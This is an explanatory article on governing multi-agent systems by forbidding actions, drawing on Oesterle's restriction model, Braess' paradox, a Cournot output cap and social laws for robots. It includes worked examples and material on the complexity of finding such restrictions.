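# Governing multi-agent systems by restricting what agents may do

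## What it means to govern agents by removing options

In a multi-agent system, several agents, which can be people, robots or programs, act on a shared environment, each with its own information or aims. When each agent looks after itself, all of them may end up worse off than they needed to be. Researchers use the word "governance" for outside influence that tries to improve the result. In restriction-based governance, a central body forbids some actions and leaves the agents free to choose among the rest. It hands out no payments or fines, and it can work without knowing what the agents want.

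*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell et al., 2004), for example, describes software that can run an electronic market for trading programs written by different people in different languages. Traders first meet in one virtual room, where a manager program groups them by the goods they want, and then move to another for a double auction, in which buyers submit bids and sellers submit offers. Each trader communicates with the market only through a go-between program, and another program checks every message against the rules for that stage of the auction. In the example run, a buyer named BIGWire tries to bid for 0 units at 18 euros. The rules forbid this, so the bid never enters the auction. The go-between reports the failure to BIGWire, but the software does not prescribe another bid.

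Stock exchanges face the same problem with more at stake. Trading algorithms place most of the orders. Oesterle (2024) points out in *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* that regulators want to prevent sudden crashes while leaving investors room to profit from complex, secret strategies. Dictating every order would defeat the purpose of the exchange. Michael Oesterle, a computer scientist at the University of Mannheim who published as Michael Pernpeintner until 2021, has worked out the theory of restricting what agents may do in the most detail.

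### Agents, payoffs and equilibrium

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. BIGWire and a driver picking a route are both agents. An action is something an agent can do at a given moment, such as submitting a bid, and the agent's action space is the set of all the actions it can take at that moment. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent, such as a trader's profit. A game consists of the agents, their action spaces and the payoff each agent gets from every combination of actions.

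Oesterle uses the following game, in which two agents simultaneously choose action a, b or c. The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. If agent 2 plays b, agent 1 gets 0 from a, 2 from b and 3 from c, so its best response is c. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. This game has exactly one, in which both agents play c, because an agent that switched to a or b alone would drop from 1 to 0. Social welfare is the sum of the payoffs. It is 2 at the equilibrium and 4 when both play b,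 the highest total in the table. It doesn't depend on how the payoffs are divided, so 4 and 0 would score as well as 2 and 2.

Both agents can see from the table that they would each do better if both played b, but knowing this is not enough to make them do it. An agent that expects the other to play b earns 3 by playing c, and in a single round neither can punish the other later or bind itself to a promise. If somebody forbids both agents to play c, b becomes each agent's best response to anything the other can still do, and the equilibrium moves to both playing b. In some other games, forbidding an action makes the outcome worse.

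The governor is the body or program that sets restrictions. It has its own objective, a function that scores outcomes. This is usually social welfare, but a road authority might instead care about noise, wear on the road surface or toll revenue.

### Where a governor can step in

Agents and their environment interact in a loop: the agents observe the environment and act on it, and it then changes and yields payoffs. Oesterle identifies four points in this loop at which a governor can intervene, and a trading platform could use any of them:

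- **Observations.** The platform hides rival bids until the round closes.
- **Rewards.** It charges a fee for every cancelled order. Researchers call such added payments and penalties reward shaping.
- **Actions.** It refuses orders above a certain size.
- **The environment's response.** It changes the procedure by which it pairs buyers with sellers.

Restriction changes only which actions the agents may take. It does not change the payoffs of the remaining actions or how each agent makes decisions.

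Oesterle sets aside interventions on observations and on the environment's response, calling them "somewhat artificial" and of little use in real systems. That seems hasty for markets, where operators decide what traders see of each other's orders and how those orders become trades. Still, most research has focused on rewards and actions, so those are the natural two to compare.

### One round under a restriction

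Oesterle's model, the action-space restricted multi-agent system, extends a standard description of repeated interaction in which agents may see only part of the situation. It adds the governor's objective and a restriction function for each agent.

A round begins with the environment in some state s, for instance the list of all open orders. The governor looks at s and works out, for each agent i, which actions stay open:

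ρᵢ(s) ⊆ Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is agent i's action space, ρᵢ is its restriction function, and ρᵢ(s) is the set of actions that the agent may still take in state s. The term "restriction" refers to this set of allowed actions. The governor announces each agent's set. Each agent combines this with its own observation of the state and picks an action by any method that gives forbidden actions probability zero. All agents choose at once. Their joint choice and the current state determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state if chance plays a part, and the next round begins.

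Between rounds, the governor may revise its restriction functions. It uses its objective to score what has happened and looks for restrictions that would score higher. It need not revise them after every round, and Oesterle finds it plausible that a governor should keep a set of restrictions until it has observed their effect for long enough. Meanwhile, the agents can change their strategies, partly because of the restrictions, so the governor's observations may already be out of date.

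Oesterle treats the agents as black boxes, so the governor never needs to know their goals or reasoning. The model assumes only that the governor can observe the agents' actions and limit which actions are available to them.

The definition allows the empty set as a restriction, but an agent with no actions left could not take its turn. In a simulated smart home, where agents switch lights, heating and other devices, Oesterle avoids this by giving every agent a neutral action (doing nothing) that the governor cannot take away.

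The model also allows the governor to treat agents differently, and two special cases limit that freedom. Under a uniform restriction, every agent faces the same rule, as when the platform refuses orders above 100 shares from anyone. Under a conditional restriction, an agent's options depend on what it observes, so agents that observe the same thing have the same options. Oesterle defends conditional restrictions as fair because they depend only on agents' current situation, not their identity.

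To measure how heavily a governor intervenes, Oesterle uses the degree of restriction, the forbidden share of an agent's action space:

dᵢ = 1 − |ρᵢ(s)| / |Aᵢ|

The vertical bars denote the number of actions in a set. An agent in the table game that loses c keeps two of its three actions, so its degree of restriction is 1/3. The system's degree of restriction is the average over all agents. When agents choose from a continuous range, such as any price between 0 and 100, the length of the allowed range replaces the count.

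Degrees of restriction from different publications are not always comparable, because the formula changed. *Toward a Self-Learning Governance Loop for Competitive Multi-Attribute MAS* (Pernpeintner, 2021), published under the author's former name, counts combinations of actions instead of each agent's own actions. The table game has nine combinations, and banning c for both agents leaves four, so the degree of restriction is 5/9, or about 0.56. The later formula gives 0.33 for the same ban. Both formulas give an action that nobody would ever use the same weight as an agent's favourite.

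### Bans that bind and rules that agents can break

The auction software has two kinds of rule. The first is a hard constraint, which makes a forbidden action impossible. For example, no agent can bid for 0 units, because the software drops the message. The second kind creates an obligation. A buyer who accepts an offer must pay, and the software adds the debt to a list and removes it once the buyer has paid. Esteva and colleagues call rules that create such obligations norms. In the wider literature, a norm is a rule that agents can break, usually with a sanction for those who do.

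A hard constraint requires control over the channel through which agents act. A digital platform's operator has this control because every action reaches the platform as a message that the operator can discard. A road authority has less control. It can close a road with barriers, but barriers don't keep drivers to the speed limit. Norms don't require this control, but they only steer agents that know about them and care about the sanction, so a trader who finds the fine trivial will pay it and continue as before.

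Oesterle's model assumes hard constraints throughout. He concedes that this moves the question of compliance up a level, and that a real-world governor needs a plan for dealing with agents who get around the rules, by physical force if necessary. His results therefore apply most safely to systems that run entirely in software.

Even a hard constraint doesn't determine what happens when an agent tries to take a forbidden action. Suppose a platform caps orders at 100 shares and a trader wants 150. With masking, the trader learns the cap first and chooses from the permitted orders. With replacement, the trader submits the order for 150, and the platform substitutes either a random permitted order or the nearest one, which is 100. The basic form of Oesterle's model uses masking, since every agent receives its set of allowed actions before it acts. The auction software instead rejects a forbidden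 bid and lets the trader try again, which becomes slow when most options are forbidden.

Masking only works if agents can handle a set of available actions that changes from round to round, but most learning programs expect inputs and outputs of a fixed size. The common workaround is a list with one yes-or-no entry per action. This works well for a board game but is clumsy for the video game Dota 2, where the list would have 1,837,080 entries. Oesterle knows of no equivalent for continuous choices, other than dividing the range into discrete pieces. Replacement works even on agents that have no information about the rule. However, when an action is replaced, an agent that learns from results may attribute them to the action it chose instead of the one carried out.

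Agents can still gain from having options removed. In a test that Tim Grams contributed to Oesterle's thesis, a learning agent had to reach a goal across a 15-by-15 field with seven obstacles it could not sense, choosing a direction at each step. Without restrictions, it often got stuck repeating a blocked move. When each forbidden direction it chose was replaced with the nearest permitted one, it reached the goal in a much larger share of the test runs, though its routes were still long compared with the shortest path.

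A designer can fix the rules before the agents arrive, or a governor can keep adapting them in response to behaviour it has observed or forecasts. Fixed rules are easier for agents to learn because they don't change, but the designer has to anticipate every combination of behaviour. A cautious designer then forbids so much that the agents have hardly any choice left, and a lenient one leaves gaps that strategic agents will find. An adaptive governor can close the gaps, but each revision disrupts the agents' behaviour again, and the effect of the new rules takes time to become visible.

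### From social laws to learned restrictions

The idea entered artificial intelligence research through robots. *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1992) gave a preliminary account of social laws. The later journal article, *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995), mentions a plan to put about 100 mobile robots into a new building at Stanford, with members of the department each programming their own. No single person could program them all. Having the robots negotiate at every encounter might overwhelm them, and having them appeal to a central arbiter might overwhelm the arbiter. A law such as "keep to the right of the path" is a compromise between programming every robot centrally and resolving each encounter as it happens. It rules out some plans for every programmer, but in exchange every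 programmer can count on there being no head-on collisions.

In the formal model of 1995, a social law is a hard constraint because a forbidden action leads to no next state. In practice, the law would have held only as long as the programmers respected it. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that the theory assumes obedience to the designer's law, and that some laws may look irrational once different people design the agents.

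Electronic institutions, which Oesterle traces to work by Pablo Noriega in 1997, dropped the assumption that agents would obey. The auction software is one example. Its developers expected self-interested and possibly fraudulent participants, so they put their own programs between the agents and the market. A human designer still wrote the rules, which stayed the same while the market ran. Later electronic institutions could adapt their rules while running, for example with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the rules that work best.

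Oesterle's project began with the opposite intention. Pernpeintner (2020), in *Achieving Emergent Governance in Competitive Multi-Agent Systems*, planned to govern "without restricting the agents' behavior" and named prohibition as an instrument to avoid. The plan relied on a governing player that would see the other players' moves and then make its own in the same time step, changing the environment to encourage cooperation. Such a move intervenes in how the environment responds to the players, which is more or less the approach that the 2024 thesis dismisses as artificial. One of the plan's research questions, however, was whether full autonomy is compatible with effective governance at all and, if not, which restrictions are necessary.

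Pernpeintner's 2021 proposal holds the environment's response fixed, like the laws of nature, and has the governor act as a legislature that decides what agents are allowed to do. The governor relies only on public information, namely the agents' actions and the changes of state that follow. The proposal doesn't have the governor rely on the agents' preferences because actions are poor evidence of them. An agent may be anticipating a rival's move, giving way to a stronger opponent, or trying to mislead the others.

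Oesterle writes that he knows of no earlier work that shaped action spaces to align the selfish equilibrium of several agents with the social optimum. Read broadly, the claim is hard to accept, because researchers had been using social laws to rule out actions for the common benefit since the early 1990s. It is more convincing if limited to a governor that derives its bans from observed behaviour and keeps revising them towards a stated objective.

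## How removing an option can leave every agent better off, or worse

Consider a single agent that knows exactly what each of its actions will bring, in surroundings that don't react to rules. Forbidding one of its actions cannot help it. If the forbidden action was not its best, the agent carries on as before. If it was, the agent has to settle for something no better. Write A for the full action space, R for the part that stays open and u(a) for the payoff from action a. Then, whenever R ⊆ A:

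max u(a) over R ≤ max u(a) over A

Both conditions matter. The learning agent in the obstacle field gained from restrictions because they gave it information about obstacles it could not sense.

With several agents, the inequality holds for each agent only as long as the others don't change what they do. A ban that applies to everyone changes what the others do. In the table game, banning c for both agents raises each payoff from 1 to 2. If c is banned only for agent 1, agent 2 keeps playing c, so agent 1's payoff falls from 1 to 0 and agent 2's rises from 1 to 3. An agent that gains from a common ban therefore gains because the ban restricts the other agent.

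The inequality also limits what the governor can achieve. Oesterle points out that a restriction can never raise the best total the agents could reach, because it leaves fewer combinations to choose from. It can help only by moving the equilibrium closer to that best total, so it cannot help where selfish play already reaches it.

### Braess' paradox

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a road network in which an extra road makes every trip longer. In a common version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide and take 45 minutes in any traffic. Drivers would leave a slower route, so they split evenly between the two, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

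Then a link road opens from A to B, with a travel time of effectively zero. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, while a wide one always takes 45. So the fastest trip uses both narrow roads and the link, whatever the other drivers do. All the drivers take it, and the trip now lasts 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

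Closing the link removes one of each driver's three routes (a degree of restriction of 1/3) and saves everyone 15 minutes. No driver can get this saving alone, because a driver who gives up the link while the others still use it takes 5 minutes longer.

The link would be useful if somebody could assign the routes. The best plan would send 500 drivers over the link and 1,750 along each of the old routes, for an average of 64.7 minutes. Closing the link rules out this plan, but selfish drivers would never have followed it. *D3C* (2020) reports the same problem among programs that learn their routes. In a network of this kind, agents that each adjusted their own choices step by step to shorten their commute settled at the bad equilibrium, where commutes took 80/65 times as long as at the optimum.

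Whether closing the link helps depends on the number of drivers. With 2,000 drivers, the link cuts the trip from 55 minutes to 40, and closing it would hurt everyone. The link starts to do harm above 3,000 drivers. Above 9,000 it makes no difference, because the narrow roads are so slow that nobody wants to use both. Pas and Principio found in 1997 that, for given roads, the paradox in Braess' network occurs only at intermediate levels of demand, as Moreira and Zverovich (2026) recount in *Hierarchical Traffic Networks*.

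Oesterle combines two such networks so that they share roads. When most drivers travel between one pair of places, closing a certain road shortens their trip from 17 time steps to 15. When most travel between the other pair, the same closure lengthens the trip from 25 to 26, and the governor must also close a second road to bring it down to 24. A permanent closure would therefore be wrong part of the time.

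### How much a closure can save, and how often one helps

A closure can save at most the difference between the total travel time at equilibrium and the lowest total that any assignment of routes could achieve. The ratio of the equilibrium total to the lowest total is called the price of anarchy. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Jeong and Gastner, 2007) illustrates it with ten travellers who can take a narrow bridge or a wide freeway. The bridge takes as many minutes as it has travellers, and the freeway always takes 10. At equilibrium all ten use the bridge, for a total of 100 minutes. An even split gives the lowest total, 25 + 50 = 75 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 100/75 = 4/3.

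No network with affine delays can have a price of anarchy above 4/3. An affine delay is a fixed time plus an amount proportional to the traffic, which covers all the roads in the examples so far. The bound also limits what closures can achieve, because the new equilibrium cannot beat the best assignment on the remaining roads, which cannot beat the best one on the full network. So the old equilibrium takes at most 4/3 as long as the new one, and a closure can cut travel time by at most a quarter. In the example with 4,000 drivers, the ratio is 80/65, or about 1.23. *Braess's Paradox in Expanders* (Chung, Young and Zhao) describes a simplified version of Braess' network that reaches the limit, where closing the link cuts travel time from 2 to 3/2. *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks* (Lu and Miller, 2026) reduces the limit to about 1.21 for a single road added to a square street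 grid where all the original streets have the same delay function.

A high price of anarchy doesn't guarantee that a closure will help. In the ten-traveller example, closing the bridge sends everybody to the freeway and closing the freeway leaves everybody on the bridge, so the total is 100 minutes either way. The ceiling also doesn't apply to roads that clog suddenly. Oesterle cites work showing that the paradox can be arbitrarily severe when delays can rise with any power of the traffic.

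Valiant and Roughgarden proved that, as a random network grows, it becomes almost certain that the paradox arises at some traffic level, where closing some set of roads shortens equilibrium travel time by a constant factor. Chung and colleagues extended this result to expanders, networks in which every group of junctions has many neighbours outside the group, and called the paradox "ubiquitous" there. Both results rely on a traffic level chosen to suit the network. Oesterle cites evidence that the paradox is much less likely when the traffic level is random.

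The paradox also looks rarer when researchers ask whether one particular road does harm. Lu and Miller examined grids of up to 100 by 100 blocks in which every street leads towards the destination. The share of possible extra roads that could cause the paradox under at least some choice of delays peaked at about 4%, in grids roughly twice as long as they are wide, and was zero in square grids smaller than 7 by 7. Moreira and Zverovich kept Braess' four junctions but assigned each road a random class, from motorway down to local street. In most of their simulations, fewer than 1% of the networks could produce the paradox at any traffic level. They warn against treating this figure as the paradox's frequency on real roads.

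Youn and colleagues simulated the main streets of three cities. For Boston, they mapped 246 one-way street segments and sent 10,000 vehicles an hour from Harvard Square to Boston Common, with delays that rose very steeply as a street filled. At equilibrium, drivers spent about 30% more time on the road than under the best assignment of routes. The researchers then closed one segment at a time and recalculated the equilibrium.

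| City | Street segments | Single closures that cut travel time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 246 | 6 | 2.4% |
| London | 217 | 7 | 3.2% |
| New York | 319 | 12 | 3.8% |

In Boston, most of the other closures made traffic worse, so a governor that closed streets at random would usually increase delays. The counts cover only one origin and destination per city, and a street that delays traffic between those two points may be essential for other journeys. Still, the counts show that helpful closures can exist in street layouts that nobody designed to produce them.

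Evidence from actual road closures is weaker. New York closed Broadway to cars near Times Square in 2009 to relieve congestion, and major road investments in Stuttgart improved traffic as expected only after the city closed a cross-street. These cases fit the paradox, but a city cannot hold the number of drivers constant when it closes a road, so any improvement may have had other causes.

Closing a road can help some drivers and leave others no better off. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, gives an example with two groups of drivers heading to a city, one from a suburb and the other from a village. Suburban drivers can take a direct road, which takes 60 minutes, or go through the village, which takes 15 minutes to the village and another 30 to the city if the road is empty. They crowd onto the village road until the queue makes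 this route as slow as the direct one. By then, the villagers' trip to the city has grown from 30 minutes to 45. Closing the road from the suburb to the village saves the villagers 15 minutes, while the suburban drivers' trip still takes 60.

### A cap on output, and the buyers who pay for it

*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) likens Braess' paradox to the prisoner's dilemma and to price competition between two sellers. In all three games, the players would do better if they colluded, or if somebody forced them to act as though they had. Collusion among the drivers hurts nobody in the model, but collusion among sellers hurts buyers by raising prices.

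The Cournot game, which goes back to the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838, shows why. Two firms make the same product and decide simultaneously how much to produce. Oesterle and Sharon (2022), in *Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, use a version in which the price is 120 minus the total output and each unit costs 12 to make. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, firm 1 earns

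q₁ × (120 − q₁ − q₂ − 12) = q₁ × (108 − q₁ − q₂)

Its best response to q₂ is 54 − q₂/2. The two firms' best responses meet where each makes 36 units. The price is then 48, and each firm earns 36 × 36 = 1,296.

An extra unit lowers the price of both firms' goods, but the firm producing it counts only the loss on its own. Both therefore produce more than would maximise their joint profit. Suppose the governor caps output at 27 units per firm. If one firm produces 27, the other's best response would be 40.5, so each produces as much as the cap allows. The price rises to 66, and each firm earns 27 × 54 = 1,458, which is 12.5% more than without the cap. The cap is a clear success by social welfare, the measure Oesterle and Sharon use.

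The buyers are not players in this game and appear only in the price formula, but we can use that formula to calculate what they lose. The first unit goes to a buyer willing to pay almost 120, the next to one willing to pay slightly less, and so on. The buyers' surplus is the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay, added up over all units. If total output is Q, the surplus is Q²/2.

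| | No cap | Cap of 27 per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 72 | 54 |
| Price | 48 | 66 |
| Profit of both firms | 2,592 | 2,916 |
| Buyers' surplus | 2,592 | 1,458 |
| Total | 5,184 | 4,374 |

The firms gain a total of 324 and the buyers lose 1,134. Most of the buyers' loss, 972, is the extra 18 they pay on each of the 54 units still sold. The other 162 is the surplus they would have had from units the firms no longer make. The rule therefore reduces the combined surplus of firms and buyers by 810. It has the same effect as a cartel, since 54 units is what a monopolist would produce. The firms don't have to trust each other, because the governor enforces the agreement.

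A governor that also counted the buyers' payoffs would impose the opposite rule, requiring each firm to make at least 54 units. The two firms would then sell 108 units at a price of 12 and earn nothing, and the total would rise to 5,832, all of it going to the buyers. The theory doesn't favour either rule. Oesterle and Sharon's results on finding restrictions hold for any governor's objective, so whoever writes the objective chooses whose payoffs to include. If the objective for a market leaves out the customers, a rule meant to prevent harmful competition also prevents competition that benefits them.

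### What a helpful restriction has to forbid

Some games have several equilibria, and a governor cannot choose which of them the agents will reach. Oesterle and Sharon therefore judge a restriction by its worst equilibrium, the one that scores lowest on the governor's objective. They prove a simple condition that any restriction must meet to raise that score:

1. Take an equilibrium of the unrestricted game, and suppose that the restriction still allows every action in it.
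2. Before the restriction, no agent could gain by switching alone to any other action.
3. The restriction adds no new actions and changes no payoffs, so there is still no switch that pays. The combination remains an equilibrium.
4. If it was a worst equilibrium before, the agents can still end up there. The worst outcome under the restriction is therefore no better than it was.

A restriction that improves the worst equilibrium must forbid at least one action from each worst equilibrium, though not necessarily the same action. For example, if the worst equilibria are both agents playing a and both agents playing b, the governor has to forbid a and b.

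The condition rules out many bans in advance. Once the link road is open, nobody uses the wide road from A to End, so closing that road leaves every driver at 80 minutes. Forbidding a in the table game does not help either, because neither agent plays a at the equilibrium. Oesterle and Sharon's search program saves time by testing only bans on actions that occur in the current worst equilibrium.

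Meeting the condition is not enough, however. Suppose the governor of the Cournot market sees both firms making 36 units and forbids every quantity strictly between 30 and 42. A firm whose rival makes 30 would like to make 39, and the closest allowed quantity is 42. A firm whose rival makes 42 would like to make 33, and the closest allowed quantity is 30. In the new equilibrium, one firm makes 30 and the other makes 42. Total output is still 72, the price is still 48, and the firms' joint profit is still 2,592, but 216 of that profit has shifted from the firm making 30 to the firm making 42.

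### How a restriction can backfire

The firms in the last example replaced one harmful quantity with another and ended up no worse off in total. In other games the replacement is worse than the original. Oesterle gives a game in which two agents earn 4 each if both play c and 2 each if both play b. If they choose differently, the one that plays c earns 6 and the other earns 3. Playing c is the best response to either action, so both play c, for a total of 8. The highest possible total is 9, when one plays b and the other c. A governor that notices the shortfall and forbids c pushes both agents to b, and the total drops to 4. (Oesterle's version has a third action, a, and describes both playing c as the only equilibrium. Both playing a is an equilibrium too, so the example works better without it.)

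No uniform ban can produce the total of 9, because the agents would have to act differently while facing the same rule. Oesterle and Sharon accept that uniform restrictions are unlikely to be enough in games of this kind. The governor could allow one agent only b and the other only c, but it would then be making every decision itself and choosing which agent gets 6 and which gets 3.

Forbidding an action that nobody uses can also do harm. Suppose two firms must each choose a technical standard. Each earns 3 if both adopt the new one and 1 if both keep the old one. If they choose different standards, their products don't work together and both earn nothing. A firm can instead buy an adapter that works with everything. The adapter always earns that firm 2, and its partner earns 3 with the new standard or 1 with the old. The only equilibrium is for both to adopt the new standard, because a firm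 whose partner keeps the old one would buy the adapter, and the partner would then do best to switch to the new standard. If the adapter is forbidden, both keeping the old standard also becomes an equilibrium, so the firms could end up earning 1 each instead of 3.

Banning adapters can do harm even though nobody owns one at the equilibrium. Without adapters, a firm whose partner keeps the old standard can do no better than keep it too, so both keeping the old standard becomes an equilibrium, with a total of 2 instead of 6. The proof guarantees that the good equilibrium still exists, but the agents may no longer reach it. A governor that only watches what agents do will miss that an unused option can give them a way out of a bad situation.

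Finally, a ban may leave no stable combination of actions. Suppose two agents can each play rock, paper or scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, or stay out and earn 2. Both stay out. If the governor forbids staying out, they must play ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where at least one agent would always rather have chosen something else. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which each agent settles on a definite action, though it still has an equilibrium in which both choose at random and average zero. Agents that keep switching to their best response will cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. Oesterle and Sharon's proof that their search finds the best restriction assumes that every restricted game has a pure equilibrium.

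## Finding a good restriction when the game is known

If the governor knows every action and what it leads to, it could in principle test every restriction and keep the best, but there are usually too many to test. With 10 actions, there are 1,023 uniform restrictions that leave at least one action open. With 50 actions there are more than 10¹⁵, and with a continuous range, such as a firm's output, there are infinitely many. A practical method has to find the best restriction without testing most of the others.

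### Laws that keep every goal within reach

Shoham and Tennenholtz looked for a law under which every agent can get where it wants to go, rather than the law with the highest total payoff. In their model, the designer names a set of focal states, the situations that agents may want to reach, such as standing at a certain shelf in a warehouse. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan guaranteed to take it from the first to the second, whatever the other agents do within the law. The plan can include different moves depending on where the agent ends up along the way.

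A stricter law makes the result of each remaining action more predictable, because other agents can interfere in fewer ways, but it also leaves fewer actions to plan with. Without traffic rules, a left turn at a junction may end in a crash. A law against all movement would prevent every crash, but it would also prevent robots from reaching their shelves.

Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out several laws by hand for robots on an n × n grid, where two robots on the same square count as a collision. The simplest law makes every robot follow the same loop through all the squares. The robots need no sensors and never collide, and each can reach any square within n² steps. But on a 100 × 100 grid, a robot has to make 9,999 moves to reach the square directly behind it.

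A better law works only if robots can sense others one square away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the squares. Robots cross junctions in order of arrival and follow a fixed procedure inside each block. If the number of robots is at most on the order of √n, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n steps. A trip of n steps can take up to about three times as long as it would without other robots, but each robot can plan its own errands without knowing the others' plans.

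### Why a computer may not find a useful law

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law, given a description of the agents and their focal states, is NP-complete. A program can quickly check whether a proposed law is useful, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known method solves all such problems without the running time growing very rapidly as the problems get larger.

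The proof translates a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a search for a law. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not-z", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause contains at least one true part. The translation works as follows:

1. Each clause becomes a step on a path. An agent at clause 1 has to get past it to reach clause 2, and so on to the end.
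2. Each part of a clause becomes an action. The action "x" moves the agent forward only if the law forbids the action "not-x", and the other way round.
3. The focal states include the start and the end of the path. One extra action always leads back to the start.

A useful law must allow a way past every clause. It can't rely on "x" at one clause and "not-x" at another, because each works only if the law forbids the other. A useful law therefore gives a solution to the 3-SAT puzzle, so a fast method for finding useful laws would also solve 3-SAT fast.

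This is less discouraging than it sounds, since the designer has to find the law only once, before the agents start. The problem becomes manageable if an agent's state splits into a few components, such as a robot's position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component. People can also see that "keep to the right" is useful without simulating anyone's route.

### Laws that forbid less, and laws that are easier to follow

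One system can have many useful laws. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, offer two criteria for choosing among them. A useful law is minimal if no other useful law forbids only part of what it forbids. Their example is a ring of stations on which robots can move one station forward, move one back or stay put. A law that makes every robot move forward all the time is useful but far from minimal. The following law is minimal:

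- A robot may not stay put if there is another robot directly behind it.
- A robot may move back only if the two stations behind it are free.

Robots can still always move forward, so they can reach every station. When nobody is close behind, they can also wait or turn back.

The other criterion is simplicity, which depends on how many situations an agent has to tell apart to obey. On a country road, drivers may overtake only if no car is coming the other way, so they must be able to see oncoming cars. At night with poor headlights, a ban on all overtaking is safer because drivers can obey it without seeing far. In the ring, "always move forward" is as simple as a law can be, while the minimal law requires robots to look behind them. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that no law for the ring is both minimal and simple, so the designer has to decide whether giving the robots more freedom is worth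 paying for the sensors they need to look behind them.

Neither criterion makes the computation easier. Even when a law is known to be useful, deciding whether it would still be useful with one prohibition lifted is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The newly allowed action might put another agent in surroundings whose behaviour it doesn't know, and working out whether that agent still has a reliable plan is itself hard. It is also NP-hard to decide whether any useful law allows the same actions in every state, even if the law must be identical for all agents.

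Fitoussi and Tennenholtz show that a program can quickly find a minimal law when each of two agents has a fixed plan that it must be able to carry out. The program goes through the states that one agent could reach and forbids only the actions that would stop the other from following its plan. It then does the same with the roles reversed.

### One rule for everybody

A useful law guarantees that agents can reach their goals, but the designer doesn't predict what selfish agents will do. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz mention choosing the law that scores best for the designer instead, but they set this approach aside because they care more about flexibility. Oesterle and Sharon adopt it. Their governor knows every agent's payoffs and wants the restriction whose worst equilibrium scores highest.

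Finding a good restriction is trivial if the governor may restrict each agent separately. The governor finds the combination of actions with the highest score and allows each agent only its own action from that combination. This amounts to central command, so Oesterle and Sharon require uniform restrictions, which they also consider fairer.

Restricting all agents in the same way can rule out the highest total payoff, as a two-player version of Braess' paradox shows. Each agent can play a, b or c, and b is always a best response, so both play b and earn 1 each. If the governor bans b, one agent plays a, the other plays c, and they earn 2 each. The highest possible total is 5, when exactly one agent plays b. Separate restrictions could impose this outcome, but the agent barred from b would earn at most 1 and the other at least 4. A uniform restriction can't produce it, because both agents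 will play b if they are allowed to. Agents under the same restriction can still act differently, as they do when b is banned, but only if each prefers to.

A uniform rule doesn't guarantee freedom either. The winding loop on the robot grid is the same law for every robot, yet it dictates every move by prescribing one direction for each square. A one-round game has no squares on which to base different moves, so a uniform rule that dictates everything makes all the agents do the same thing.

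### A search that cuts where the agents are

Oesterle and Sharon's search program is called SOAR, for Socially Optimal Action-Space Restrictor. Oesterle's thesis renames it AROGU. It handles games in which each agent picks a number from a range, such as an output between 0 and 108. It works like this:

1. Start with the full range as the first candidate, and record the score of its worst equilibrium.
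2. Take the next untreated candidate and find its worst equilibrium.
3. For each action that an agent plays in that equilibrium, make a new candidate by cutting out everything within a small distance ε of the action.
4. Discard new candidates that are empty or that have come up before. Score the others by their worst equilibrium, remember the best so far, and add them to the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty, and return the best candidate.

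To improve on a candidate restriction, a new one has to remove at least one action played in the candidate's worst equilibrium, so the program can skip all others. If three agents play 10, 20 and 30 in that equilibrium, the program only needs to try three new candidates, each removing one of those numbers.

The search always ends, because each cut removes everything within ε of its centre. The centres of successive cuts are therefore at least ε apart, and a range of length L has room for at most about L/ε of them. With a range of 10, an ε of 0.1 and two agents, the program makes at most 100 cuts in a row, each in one of at most two places. That still allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁰.

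In the Cournot game, the program needed only 912 equilibrium calculations for a range of 10 and 1,513 for a range of 13. The number grew roughly with the square of the range, so the market with a range of 108 would need about 98,000. Oesterle and Sharon credit the pruning. The check for duplicates must matter too, because the cuts in this game always merge into a single gap, and very many sequences of cuts lead to the same one.

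These counts treat each equilibrium calculation as a single step. Oesterle and Sharon assume that an oracle exists to perform it. They can build one for their experiments because the payoffs are quadratic. As a firm's output rises, its profit follows a parabola, so its best choice is the output at the top or, if that is forbidden, one of the nearest allowed outputs on either side. The oracle has the two firms respond to each other in turn until neither can gain by changing its output.

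No efficient oracle is known for games in general. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) cites the known result that finding an equilibrium is intractable even if agents may choose at random, and shows that finding an outcome in which no agent picks its worst response can be just as hard. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* shows that even deciding whether a game has an equilibrium with high social welfare is hard. This result applies directly to a governor that hopes for the best equilibrium, but the oracle has to find the worst one.

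### What the search found

Oesterle and Sharon ran the Cournot game with ranges from 10 to 200. In every case the program raised joint profit by about 12.5% and forbade about 25% of the range, as they had calculated. A wider range only changes the scale of the game, so these runs confirm that the program works on this game but offer little evidence about others.

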